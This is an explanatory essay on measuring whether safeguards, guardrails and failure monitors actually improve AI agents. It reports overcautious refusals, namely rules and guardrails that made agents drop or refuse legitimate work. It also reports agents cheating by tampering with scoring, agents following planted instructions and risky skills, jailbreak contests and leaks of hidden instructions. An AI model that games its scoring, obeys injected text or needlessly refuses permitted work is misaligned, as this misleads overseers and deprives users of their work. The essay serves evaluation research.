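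GPT-6.1-sol is more recent than any agent in ReInBench, so the low figure is probably due to the kinds of errors tested and how recovery was scored. Every error in *SecondChance* had altered stored data and still needed repair. Some errors gave no warning. For example, the software reports success when an agent switches on roaming for the wrong phone line. Most of the agents were also continuing a run that another model had started. The researchers could demonstrate a fix for only 57 of the 129 errors, and they proved that 15 could not be fixed. A complete recovery required the agent to correct the error, leave protected data intact and finish the task. On some tasks, the agent also had to tell the user what had gone wrong.

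A run can meet some of these requirements without meeting the others. On one set of tasks, 40 of 84 successful runs left the original error in place, and in some of them the agent never reversed a duplicate payment. An evaluator who measured recovery by task success would count those runs as recoveries. On another set of tasks, agents given repair instructions fixed an error in 84 runs but later undid the fix in 13 of them. ReInBench would record such a case as a recovery followed by a new error.

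In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) define recovery more strictly. They deliberately lead an agent off course and count a recovery only if the agent returns the computer to its earlier state, which they check partly by replaying the rest of a successful run. EvoCUA-32B, an open model trained for computer use, had an average recovery rate below 1% when left alone. Many of their tasks come from OSWorld, which ReInBench also uses for its computer-use runs, but ReInBench counts a valid route around the error as a recovery too. An agent that finishes the job but leaves a stray window open could therefore count as recovered in ReInBench but not in *Lost in Recovery*.

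The choice of runs matters as much as the definition. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs. A problem was flagged in 31% of them, but no response removed the error. The sample was almost bound to give this result, because the study traced each failure back to the error that caused it, and runs in which an agent fixed such an error in time would often have succeeded and so been left out. *Failure as a Process* also included successful coding runs, and found that 71% of these had recovered from at least one error. A baseline drawn only from failed runs will therefore understate spontaneous recovery and make almost any safeguard look effective.

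### Runs that end too soon

Some errors are still unresolved when the run stops. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) describes a coding agent that made 183 failed attempts to edit the same file before reaching its cost limit. It might have succeeded with a larger budget, though that seems unlikely. Statisticians call such cases censored, because observation stopped before the event of interest, here recovery, had occurred.

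ReInBench counts these errors as unrecovered, so its 54.8% is the share of errors that went away before the run ended. A higher step limit could raise that share. This doesn't bias the comparison if the safeguarded runs have the same limit. If their limit is higher, the extra time alone may produce recoveries that are then attributed to the safeguard.

The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for survival times, makes better use of censored cases. At each step *s*, let *n*ₛ be the number of errors still open in runs that are still going, and *d*ₛ the number that recover at that step. The estimated share of errors still open after step *t* is the product of

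1 − *d*ₛ/*n*ₛ

over all steps up to *t*. Take 100 errors, of which 40 recover by step two. Suppose 20 of the other runs then hit a budget limit, and 10 of the remaining 40 errors recover by step five. A plain count gives 50% recovery. Kaplan–Meier gives 60% × 75% = 45% still open, so 55% recovery, because it doesn't assume that the 20 interrupted errors would have stayed open.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the method to how long agents go before taking an action that ends the episode, with runs censored at step 20. Ignoring censoring can badly distort estimates of duration. *Many Steps into One* (2026) measured how long a system kept using stored routines after they had gone stale. For one family of detection rules, the estimated delay was seven to eight times longer when the analysis accounted for censoring than when it took a simple average that treated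 unfinished cases as complete.

Kaplan–Meier assumes that the interrupted cases would have continued like the others. That may well be true when a server crashes. It is not true when an agent stops because it wrongly believes it has finished. That agent will never recover from its error, so the evaluator should count the case as a failure. An agent that uses up its budget in a loop is probably also less likely than average to recover. *Failure as a Process* left out 1,197 runs that ended abnormally or never completed, mainly for infrastructure reasons. Excluding them is safe for estimating recovery only if they were going no worse than the rest.

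### Baselines that expire

Even an accurate recovery rate goes out of date when the model changes. Suppose a team measured its baseline with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which recovered from 45.6% of its errors, then switched to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added a useless warning at the same time. Recovery would rise to about 66%, and the team would credit the warning with the 20-point increase. An upgrade can also hide a real effect if the new model's remaining errors are harder to recover from. The developers of all the models in ReInBench have since released newer ones, so its rates can't serve as the baseline for a current agent.

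The software around the model may also affect how often an agent recovers. In *Failure as a Process*, GPT-5 solved 34% of terminal tasks with one agent program and 45% with another. Those are success rates, but there is little reason to expect recovery rates to vary less.

Drug developers face a milder version of this problem, because diagnosis and ordinary care change over the years. For this reason, *Points to consider*, a set of recommendations on drugs for extremely rare diseases, advises using concurrent controls whenever possible. For agents, that means collecting untreated runs in the same weeks as the treated ones, with the same model and software.

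### Comparing errors of the same age

Even a current and complete baseline can be wrong if it measures recovery from a different moment than the one when the safeguard acts. Suppose agents make 100 errors and nobody intervenes. The agents resolve 40 within two steps, 10 more by step five and 5 later, and they never resolve the other 45, so the overall recovery rate is 55%. A monitor that acts only after step five deals with the 50 errors that remain, and only 5 of those (10%) would be resolved without it.

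| When the monitor acts | Errors still open | Would recover from then on | Correct baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| At onset | 100 | 55 | 55% |
| After step two | 60 | 15 | 25% |
| After step five | 50 | 5 | 10% |

If 15 of the 50 surviving errors recover after a warning, the warning has tripled their recovery rate from 10% to 30%. Comparing that 30% with the 55% baseline measured from onset would make the warning appear seriously harmful. The opposite mistake makes a safeguard look better than it is. If a useless warning is delivered at onset, 55% of errors will still recover, and an evaluator who compares that with the 10% baseline for long-standing errors will report an effect of 45 percentage points.

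In general, if *F*(*t*) is the share of errors that recover by step *t* and *F* is the share that ever do, the baseline for a monitor acting after step *t* is

(*F* − *F*(*t*)) / (1 − *F*(*t*)).

In ReInBench, agents recovered from 54.8% of errors, with a median recovery time of two steps. At least half of these recoveries, covering about 27.4% of all errors, had therefore happened by step two. At most 27.4 of the remaining 72.6 percentage points recovered later, so the correct baseline for a monitor that acts after step two is at most about 38%, assuming that few runs had already ended.

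A related error in epidemiology is called immortal time bias. Patients must survive long enough to receive a treatment, so a careless comparison makes the treatment look better than it is. With agents, the bias usually makes the safeguard look worse, because an error must go uncorrected long enough to trigger the monitor, and errors that last that long tend to be harder to recover from.

Real agents' recovery rates do fall after a failure. In *SWE-agent* (2024), a coding agent's attempt to edit a file had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but the chance fell to 57.2% after one failed attempt. The failure may have confused the agent, or the edits that failed may have been harder to begin with. *RetryRoute* (2026), a study of image editing, helps to separate these explanations because it tested several models independently on the same requests. One model satisfied 73.3% of all requests,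 but only 43.6% of those that a different model had failed once. The first model had no part in the failed attempts, so they can't have confused it, and its lower success rate shows that those requests were harder.

The remedy is to compare only errors still open at the same step. Medical researchers call the simplest version landmark analysis. The evaluator picks a point, such as five steps after onset, drops every error that has already gone away, and follows the remaining treated and untreated errors from there. In the example, this gives 30% against 10%. *Quantifying Potential Immortal Time Bias in Observational Studies in Acute Severe Infection* warns that the method ignores everything before the landmark and that its result applies only to cases lasting that long. Errors treated after the landmark also count as untreated, which makes the comparison less clear.

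A single landmark works poorly if the monitor acts at varying times. *Addressing immortal time bias in precision medicine* lists two alternatives that also apply to agents. An evaluator can match on timing, comparing an error treated after seven steps with an untreated error that was also still open after seven steps. Or the evaluator can count each error as untreated until the monitor intervenes and as treated from then on.

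The observation periods also have to end at the same point. Nanda and colleagues judged recovery over the 15 steps after a warning, whereas ReInBench followed errors to the end of the run. Meta's 91% and ReInBench's 54.8% would therefore not be comparable even if the agents and tasks were the same.

In practice, the starting point is the hardest part to match. ReInBench's annotators could see the whole run when they dated each onset, but a live monitor can record only when it raised a flag. The flag may come several steps after the onset, and the monitor will miss some errors and flag some healthy behaviour. The evaluator should therefore run the same monitor over the untreated runs and count time from its flags in both groups.

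Recovery rates from different points in a run may not show how recovery changes over time. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Recovery*, had computer-use agents resume their own failed runs between 0 and 25 steps after the decisive error, without telling them about it. GPT 5.5 completed 20.1% of tasks in at least one of three tries when it resumed immediately, and 25.5% when it resumed 20 steps later. Errors probably don't become easier to fix with age. The researchers kept only states in which the original run had not yet gone past the first clear evidence of the error, so the number of usable cases across all agents fell from 602 at the first point to 231 at the last. The late cases are therefore errors that stayed hidden for longer, and Hu and colleagues caution that each starting point selects a different part of the failures.

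The comparison has to match errors on severity as well as age. If a monitor steps in only when a run looks especially bad, the untreated errors also have to come from runs that look especially bad.

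## Attack tests with and without the safeguard

Security researchers avoid most of this matching by running a fixed set of attacks, such as harmful instructions or planted messages, against the same agent with and without the safeguard. They therefore don't have to search old logs for untreated cases that resemble the treated ones. They usually measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's aim, and take the drop in that rate as the safeguard's effect.

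The "unguarded" agent keeps its other protections, such as its model's refusals and any permission checks, so the comparison measures only what the safeguard adds to them. When two safeguards overlap, removing either one alone may change nothing, even if removing both would let every attack through.

### Blocked attacks and prevented harm

The number of blocked attacks in a safeguard's log is more convenient because it needs no untreated arm, but it can include many attacks that would have failed anyway. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026 as a public record of safety tests, covers a contest in which people made 5.7 million attempts to get AI models to break their rules. Of those attempts, 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded. An extra filter that blocked every attempt would have logged about 36 blocked attacks for each one that would otherwise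 have succeeded.

The share of blocks that prevent an unsafe run depends on the agent. In *OpenSkillRisk*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) collected 263 risky "skills" from public marketplaces. A skill is a package of instructions and code that extends what an agent can do, and these concealed hazards such as data theft. The researchers gave agents an ordinary task with each skill and no added guardrail. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code took an unsafe action in 17% of cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in Gemini CLI in 53%. A filter that removed all 263 skills would log 263 blocks for either agent but prevent 45 unsafe runs with Claude and 139 with Gemini.

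Liu and colleagues describe one outcome as "silent safe completion", in which the agent avoids the risk without mentioning it and finishes the task. If a safeguard had been installed during such a run, a reader couldn't tell from the log that the agent hadn't needed it.

In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured blocking and harm separately. Their agent, built on the older model GPT-4o, controls a simulated household robot. They ran five attack methods on 300 unsafe instructions, first with no guardrail and then with each of six guardrails. The bypass rate is the share of attacks on which the guardrail never intervenes. The hazard success rate is the share of attacks that end in simulated harm, such as a fire.

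With no guardrail, 48% of attacks ended in harm and the other 52% failed. The same agent completed only 65% of safe household tasks, which suggests that many of the attacks failed because the agent couldn't carry them out. A more capable robot might well do more harm without a guardrail. The table shows results per 100 attacks for five of the guardrails, with the reductions calculated before rounding.

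| Guardrail | What it checks | Attacks it intervened on | Attacks ending in harm | Reduction in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 48 | – |
| RoboSafe | Each action | 93 | 6 | 42 |
| MADRA | The instruction | 78 | 13 | 34 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, text only | The instruction | 60 | 20 | 28 |
| RoboGuard | The plan | 18 | 24 | 24 |
| AgentSpec | Each action | 20 | 36 | 12 |

RoboSafe intervened on 93 of every 100 attacks, but fewer than half of those interventions (42) prevented harm. It also intervened on 91% of safe instructions, so it hardly distinguished dangerous instructions from safe ones, and the share of safe tasks completed fell from 65% to 11%. AgentSpec let four in five attacks through but barely affected safe tasks, 64% of which were still completed.

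RoboGuard prevented 24 harms per 100 attacks but intervened on only 18, and the same mismatch appears for all five attack methods. A guardrail can't prevent harm in runs where it doesn't intervene. RoboGuard rejects unsafe plans and asks the agent for new ones, so the most likely explanation is that the intervention count omits runs in which it eventually accepted a revised plan. If so, a count of blocked attacks would understate its effect.

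Intervening doesn't guarantee a safe outcome either. Under one attack method, RoboSafe failed to intervene in 4.0% of runs, yet 4.3% ended in harm, so at least one run ended in harm despite an intervention. RoboSafe checks each action just before the robot performs it, and by then the robot may already have taken several others.

Using identical attacks in both arms makes the comparison fair, but it favours the safeguard because a real attacker who meets a new guardrail will look for a way around it. Two of the five attack methods that Wang and colleagues used adapt to a planning model, but neither adapts to the guardrails. Their results are therefore best read as the guardrails' effects on attackers who don't know about them.

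### From exposure to completed harm

An attack does harm only if it reaches the agent, the agent tries to carry it out, and the attempt takes effect. The overall rate is the product of three shares:

P(harm) = P(exposure) × P(attempt, given exposure) × P(harm, given attempt).

Different safeguards lower different terms.

| Link | What the evaluator counts | Safeguards that act there |
|---|---|---|
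| Exposure | Runs in which the attack reaches the agent | Filters on instructions, messages and web pages |
| Attempt | Exposed runs in which the agent tries the harmful action | Written rules, warnings, checks on the agent's plan |
| Completed harm | Attempts that take effect | Permission checks, checks on each action, review of the final reply |

In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) planted hazards in a simulated world of nine apps and measured how often agents read each hazard separately from how often they acted on it. Across 16 models, agents read text planted in a record to redirect them in 56.0% of runs. They followed it in 10.2% of all runs, and in 19.5% of the runs in which they read it. These figures are averages of each model's own rates, so multiplying 56.0% by 19.5% doesn't give exactly 10.2%. Agents read a message from another person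 asking to change the user's task more often, in 77.4% of runs, and obeyed it in 46.2% of the runs in which they read it.

An agent can't obey a malicious message it never opens, so an overall attack success rate of 10% may be low partly because some agents never saw the attack. Lia and Dipta found that more capable agents came across more of the planted hazards. If an operator upgrades the model and adds a filter at the same time, the attack success rate may therefore stay the same, because the new model would come across more attacks while the filter removes some of them.

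The safeguard's effect should be calculated from all the attacked runs. Comparing only the runs in which the agent saw the attack is misleading if the safeguard changes which runs those are. Suppose the agent reads a planted instruction in 56 of 100 unguarded runs and follows it in 11. A filter then removes the instruction from 40 of those 56 runs, all of them cases where the agent would have ignored it. The agent still follows the instruction in 11 runs, so the filter has prevented nothing. But only 16 runs are now exposed, so the rate among exposed runs rises from 20% to 69%, and the filter looks dangerous. Once the effect has been calculated from all the attacked runs, the separate links help to explain it.

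Whether a bad action causes harm often depends on the environment. Lia and Dipta also made some apps return an error that left it unclear whether an action, such as a payment, had gone through. Agents often responded badly, for example by sending the request again without checking. Among those runs, the repeat took effect a second time in 41.3%, and the app refused it in 51.2%. Counting duplicate payments would therefore miss more than half of the careless retries, while counting careless retries would overstate the damage. *OpenSkillRisk* measures attempts, because local stand-ins replace the outside services and no real data can leave.

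*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* reports rates of 82% for attempted violations and 41% for completed ones with Llama 3.1. The agent worked in a simulated bank that forbade transfers above $1,000, and the requests were ordinary ones involving some arithmetic, not attacks. The two rates come from separate sets of runs. The software blocked forbidden transfers in the runs that produced the 82% rate and let them through in the runs that produced the 41% rate. The difference between the rates therefore doesn't show that enforcement stopped half of the attempts, although the paper suggests it did.

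The 41% is therefore the rate of completed harm without the safeguard. Blocking prevented at most 41 violations per 100 scenarios, although its log would show blocked attempts in 82. It may have prevented fewer, because the model sometimes split a payment into two transfers of a permitted size. The rules also forbade this, but a check on single transfers might miss it. It is unclear why the two rates differ so much. The prompts were identical and the model's choices were deterministic, so its first forbidden attempt should have been equally common in both conditions.

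A guard can also act at the end of a run. In the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), a small model reads the record of the run and decides whether to release the agent's final reply. The researchers tested an agent built on GLM-5.1 with and without this guardrail.

| Test set | Unsafe replies, no guardrail | Unsafe replies, AgentDoG 1.5 (4 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
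| Harmful financial actions | 9 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| Leaks of hidden instructions | 109 of 260 | 70 of 260 |
| Attacks on personal agents | 33 of 35 | 15 of 35 |

The untreated arm matters most for the leaks. Two competing guards, Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3, each let through 109 unsafe replies out of 260, the same number as with no guard. Without the untreated arm for comparison, each would appear to have defeated 58% of attacks. The identical counts suggest that the researchers applied every guard to the same stored replies, which would remove chance differences between runs. With two separate sets of 16 runs, a gap as large as 9 against 3 would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

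These effects cover only harms that withholding a reply could prevent. Many of the original attacks on personal agents did their damage earlier in the run, and the researchers kept only the 35 cases they could judge from the reply. In the financial set, a reply counted as unsafe if it indicated that the agent had completed a harmful action. If the agent had already moved the money, withholding the reply would improve the score without reversing the transfer. All three sets contain only attacks, so a guard that withheld every reply would get a perfect score.

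### Gains and losses with AgentGuard

A fairer test also measures what the safeguard makes worse. Dai and Wang (2026) derived 15 written rules for coding agents from records of past failures and studied them in *AGENTGUARD*. One rule tells the agent not to weaken a failing test unless the task calls for changing it. The rules only add instructions to what the agent reads and can't block actions, so they can affect only what the agent tries to do.

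Dai and Wang gave Claude Code, running Claude Haiku 4.5, 100 tasks that had not been used to write the rules. Each task mixed legitimate work with one step meant to provoke bad behaviour, such as an unsafe request or a reference to a missing file. The agent did each task three times with the rules and three times without them, for 300 runs per arm. Every run started from a fresh copy of the same project.

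| Outcome | Without rules | With rules | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal behaviour | 207 | 80 | −42.3 (−51.7 to −33.0) |
| Provoking step handled correctly | 75 | 188 | +37.7 (28.3 to 47.0) |
| All feasible legitimate work completed | 147 | 126 | −7.0 (−17.0 to 3.0) |
| Legitimate work needlessly refused or dropped | 0 | 58 | +19.3 (12.7 to 26.7) |
| Success on every count | 65 | 105 | +13.3 (5.3 to 21.7) |

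Three reviewers then judged what the rules had done in each of the 300 guarded runs. They found 129 safety gains, where the rules prevented abnormal behaviour seen in the baseline, and 32 adverse effects. In 25 of those 32 the agent lost legitimate work, in 6 it behaved abnormally in a new way, and in 1 it did both. The remaining 139 runs showed no effect. The agent also lost legitimate work in 29 of the runs with safety gains. In all, the rules caused the loss of legitimate work in 55 runs and some kind of harm, including lost work, in 61.

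The guarded and unguarded runs share a task, but each started from scratch, so some of the 129 gains might have happened without the safeguard. Dai and Wang's counts suggest that few did. The 207 abnormal baseline runs seem to come from just 74 tasks, assuming that a task counted as abnormal if any of its three runs was. If that is right, the agent went wrong in an average of about 2.8 of the three runs per task, and an identical rerun without the rules would have gone well in at most about 15 of the 207 cases.

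The losses of legitimate work are harder to interpret. Reviewers blamed the rules for losses in 55 runs, but the number of runs that completed all their legitimate work fell by only 21, which could be due to chance. Other runs may have completed more than they did in the baseline, a gain the reviewers had no category for, or many of the 55 may have been incomplete in the baseline too.

The reviewers also knew which arm they were judging, because the rules appear in the record of every guarded run. Someone who expects the rules to work may read an ambiguous file change as acceptable when the rules are present and as abnormal when they aren't. The three reviewers agreed closely, but they could have shared this bias. It is unlikely to account for a drop from 207 to 80, but it could more easily affect the split between gains, losses and no effect, which required a judgement about cause. Removing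 the rules from the records before review would have helped, as would automatic checks of which files had changed.

### When there is little to prevent

A safeguard can't prevent more failures than would have occurred without it. In Dai and Wang's baseline, 69% of runs went wrong, which left plenty of room for improvement, but some current agents rarely fail. Gray Swan's tracker also measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the scoring. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), the test uses 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. Gray Swan found cheating in 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), in 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

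Suppose an evaluator wants to test a safeguard that halves cheating. With 100 untreated runs of GPT-6.2 Astra, there is a 45% chance of seeing no cheating at all, and then even a perfect safeguard would show no effect. The number of runs needed in each of two independent arms is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₀ is the failure rate without the safeguard and *p*₁ the rate with it. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, meaning that a useless safeguard would appear to have an effect in one test out of 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The terms in square brackets measure how much chance moves the two rates, and the denominator is the square of the gap between them.

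For a safeguard that halves the failure rate, *p*₁ is *p*₀/2 and the formula reduces to

*n* = 7.84 × (6/*p*₀ − 5).

When failures are rare, the number of runs needed is therefore almost inversely proportional to the untreated rate.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating without the safeguard | 0.8% | 50.9% |
| Cheating with a safeguard that halves it | 0.4% | 25.5% |
| Relative reduction | 50% | 50% |
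| Absolute reduction | 0.4 points | 25.5 points |
| Runs per case of cheating prevented | 250 | 4 |
| Runs needed in each arm | about 5,800 | about 53 |

The formula assumes that runs are independent. But repeats of one scenario tend to end the same way, so 5,800 runs of a few scenarios provide less information than runs of 5,800 different tasks would. Using the same scenarios in both arms partly makes up for this.

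An evaluator can use fewer runs by testing scenarios where failures are concentrated. Gray Swan's 0.8% is an average over 25 scenarios, and an agent that cheated 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the others would have the same average. Detecting a halving of the cheating rate in that scenario would take only about 196 runs per arm. The evaluator would need fresh runs for both arms because of regression to the mean, and the result would apply only to that scenario.

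Attack tests also fill the sample with cases that are likely to go wrong. A relative reduction from such a test may carry over to ordinary use if real attacks resemble the tested ones, but the absolute reduction won't. In the robot tests, the text-only version of Llama Guard 3 Vision prevented 28 harms per 100 attacks and wrongly stopped 2.7% of safe instructions. If one instruction in 1,000 were an attack, 100,000 instructions would include 100 attacks. The guardrail would prevent about 28 harms and wrongly stop about 2,700 safe instructions, nearly 100 for each harm prevented. That many wrong stops may be acceptable to prevent a house fire but not a broken plate.

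## Whole tasks run with and without a monitor

Most agent work involves no attacker, and a monitor's purpose there is to help the agent finish the task. Evaluators can test whether it does in much the same way, by running each task from the start with and without the monitor. Vasudev and colleagues did this in *The Intervention Paradox* and found that monitoring lowered one agent's success rate by 26 points. Comparing success rates is enough to establish an effect that large. Counting the tasks a monitor rescued or disrupted is harder, because two runs of the same task can end differently even when neither has a monitor.

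### An accurate critic that did harm

Vasudev and colleagues call their failure-predicting model a critic. Its 94% score for ranking failing examples above succeeding ones is an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.94, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A critic more than 20 times larger scored slightly lower, at 0.93.

When the predicted probability of failure passed 0.6, the software either undid the agent's last step (a rollback) or left the step in place and added a warning that the action might lead to failure and that the agent should reconsider. Three agents attempted 100 questions from HotPotQA, which requires combining several facts, and 30 general-assistant tasks from GAIA. A further 202 tasks came from ALFWorld, a simulated household that agents control through text. Each condition had three runs per task.

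| Benchmark | Agent's model | No critic | Rollback | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% | 34.7% |
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 67.3% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 13.3% | 12.2% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3% | 23.3% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | – |
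| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 7.9% | 8.6% |

Rollback lowered MiniMax-M2.1's score on HotPotQA by 26 points, the paper's headline loss, but lowered it by 33 or 34 points on the smaller GAIA set. On HotPotQA, the share of runs with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1% because repeated interruptions used up the agent's steps. When asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, an agent built on Qwen-3-8B identified the answer at once, but the critic interrupted it three times, and it ran through 18 steps without giving an answer.

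GLM-4.7 was much less sensitive to interventions on HotPotQA. Vasudev and colleagues attribute this partly to calibration, a rescaling of the critic's probabilities that cut interventions on that agent from 2.5 to 0.7 per task. But the table shows that GLM-4.7 scored 70.3% with rollback even without calibration, so it seems to have performed well despite the interventions rather than because there were fewer of them.

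The best result was a gain of 2.8 percentage points for Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld, from 35 successes in 606 runs to 52. The one-sided p-value, the chance of a gain at least this large if the critic did nothing, was 0.014. The p-values in the paper's tables are not corrected for testing several variants, and correcting for the four main ones would raise this one to 0.056. Vasudev and colleagues treat the gain as an indication of direction rather than a precise estimate.

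### When intervening pays

Vasudev and colleagues apply the break-even rule from the earlier 100-run example to whole tasks to explain why the same critic helped in one place and did harm in another. Let *p* be the share of tasks that fail without the critic. The recovery rate *R* is the share of those failures that become successes with the critic, and the disruption rate *D* is the share of successes without the critic that become failures with it. The change in the success rate is *pR* − (1 − *p*)*D*, which is positive only if *p* exceeds *D*/(*R* + *D*). The critic is therefore more likely to do harm when the agent usually succeeds, because there are few failures to repair and many successes to disrupt. The paper recommends estimating *p*, *R* and *D* in a pilot of about 50 tasks, run with and without the critic, and deploying the critic only if *p* exceeds the threshold by a safety margin.

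In the ALFWorld pilot, *p* was 89%, *R* was 12% and *D* was 56%. Because *p* was above the threshold of 56/(12 + 56), or 82%, intervention was worthwhile under the rule. The predicted gain was 0.89 × 12 − 0.11 × 56, or about 4.5 points. This prediction had the right sign but was larger than any gain in the full test, where the calibrated rollback recommended for pilots added about one point at most.

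The estimate of *D* rests on very few cases. With 89% of tasks failing, one pass through 50 tasks leaves five or six successes to disrupt. The published percentages are consistent with 9 disruptions among 16 successes, which would take three passes. Even if those 16 were independent, the 95% interval for *D* would run from about 30% to 80%.

Within a single pilot, the rule only restates whether the success rate went up. *pR* is the number of recoveries divided by the number of tasks, and (1 − *p*)*D* is the number of disruptions divided by the same total, so *p* exceeds the threshold exactly when recoveries outnumber disruptions. The rule adds something only when an evaluator applies *R* and *D* to a setting with a different failure rate, which assumes that they stay the same. Zhang and Chang (2026), in *Component Replacement in LLM Agents*, a review that uses this study as a worked case,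 caution that the decomposition doesn't assume that *R* and *D* stay the same. Vasudev and colleagues also expect rates from question answering to be unreliable for coding.

Some of the published rates are hard to use even where they were measured. For GLM-4.7, the pooled counts from HotPotQA and GAIA are 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions, which would be a clear net gain. But that agent's success rate didn't rise on either benchmark under any of the four main variants, so the success rates are the safer evidence.

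### Interrupting at random

A with-and-without comparison tests the critic and its intervention together. Vasudev and colleagues tested whether the critic's timing matters by keeping the rollback and replacing the critic with simpler triggers. They used Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA.

| When the software undid a step | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Never | 57% |
| At a random 20% of steps | 48% |
| At a random 50% of steps | 42% |
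| At random, as often as the critic would | 49% |
| Only after step 5 | 53% |
| When the critic's score passed 0.6 | 51% |
| When the critic's score passed 0.7 | 54% |

Intervening at random moments, but at the same rate as the critic, scored 49%, against 51% for the critic. By the paper's calculation, tests of this size can reliably detect only differences of about five points or more. In the main experiment, calibrated rollback with the same 0.6 cut-off scored 54.7%. This appears to be the same policy as the critic that scored 51%, yet the gap between those two scores is larger than the gap between the critic and random timing. The 54% at a cut-off of 0.7 is the best result from six cut-offs, so a repeat would probably score lower because of regression to the mean. Most of the harm seems to come from interrupting at all, and better timing would at best have reduced it.

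*Outcome Monitors* (2026) uses a closer control to test warnings about tools that silently return faulty results. When the detector found a fault, the control arm withheld the warning and delivered an identical one at the next result that looked normal. Two models each attempted 57 workflows, giving 114 attempts per condition. They completed 26 without warnings, 33 with correctly timed warnings and 32 with displaced ones. Correct timing raised the completion rate by 0.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4.4 to 6.1, so a modest benefit from timing remains possible. Warning after every tool result led to more completions, 46, partly because the detector never found the fault in 9 of the 57 workflows.

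Some monitors are worse than chance at selecting which answers to withhold. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), a monitor withheld answers it rated unreliable, and the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. On the 475 tasks with checkable answers, the monitor withheld 186 answers, but the agent had got only 100 of those tasks wrong when run without it. Selecting 186 tasks at random would have caught about 130 that the agent got wrong. Correct answers fell from 144 without the monitor to 41 with it.

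Even a good forecast of failure may not identify which runs are worth intervening in. *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) branched runs from shared states and found that when the failure score was above 0.7, intervening was the best action in 46% of cases and giving up was best in 48%.

### Rescues from a critic that does nothing

All of these comparisons use separate runs, and two runs of the same agent can have different outcomes even without any treatment. Suppose the agent had a 57% chance of success on every HotPotQA question, and the critic were switched on but never acted. Of the tasks that failed in the run without the critic, 57% would succeed in the run with it, and of the tasks that succeeded without it, 43% would fail. The evaluator would report a recovery rate of 57% and a disruption rate of 43%, even though the critic had no effect.

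The net effect is still correct, since 0.43 × 57 − 0.57 × 43 is zero. The same holds when tasks differ in difficulty. With an inert critic, a failure followed by a success is exactly as likely as a success followed by a failure. If each happens on a share *A* of tasks, the apparent recovery rate is *A*/*p*, the apparent disruption rate is *A*/(1 − *p*), and the deployment threshold works out as

*D*/(*R* + *D*) = *p*.

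The threshold for a useless critic is thus the failure rate without it, and a pilot falls above or below that threshold by chance. Leaving ties aside, half of all such pilots would favour deployment unless the safety margin stopped them. Chance probably also explains part of the 56% disruption rate in ALFWorld, which makes the figures there look less alarming. If an agent succeeds on a tenth of tasks, mostly by luck, it will lose many of those successes in any second run.

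Two independent runs of a task under identical conditions disagree with probability 2*s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the task's success probability. That is 49% at *s* = 0.57 but only 10% at *s* = 0.95. Evaluators rarely know *s*, but they can measure the disagreement with a null comparison, in which both arms receive the same treatment. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, reran 400 attack cases on two commercially hosted models with nothing changed. The result flipped on 13.8% of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon.

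Overall success rates can hide changes in individual cases. For a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, Bounite and Iklassov changed only a technical setting that affected the order of the agent's tools. Results differed between any two settings in 14% of cases on average, but the overall attack success rate never moved by more than 5 points because the changes mostly cancelled out, as expected in a null comparison.

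Total scores also vary between identical runs, sometimes widely. Bjarnason and colleagues found gaps of 2.2 to 6.0 points between the best and worst of ten identical runs, each covering 500 coding tasks. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), 23 runs of one 95-task configuration scored between 57.9% and 76.8%. The grading model contributed to that spread because it wrote new marking criteria each time.

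*CausalOdyssey* (2026) includes an experiment that is effectively a null comparison. Its system ranks possible rare diseases for a patient, and other agents then check and describe the result. The researchers removed these later agents one at a time. None of them could affect the ranking, yet accuracy on 624 patients changed by up to 2.4 points (p = 0.063). The largest change was an increase after they removed the agent that writes the explanation, which could be misread as evidence that this agent makes the diagnosis worse.

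### What a second unaided run recovers

One of the figures in *The Intervention Paradox* can serve as a null comparison, though it is not labeled as one. Vasudev and colleagues calculated how well each agent would do on HotPotQA if a perfect judge picked the better of two completed runs. They compared this with an ideal intervention, in which the critic acts only on tasks the agent would otherwise fail.

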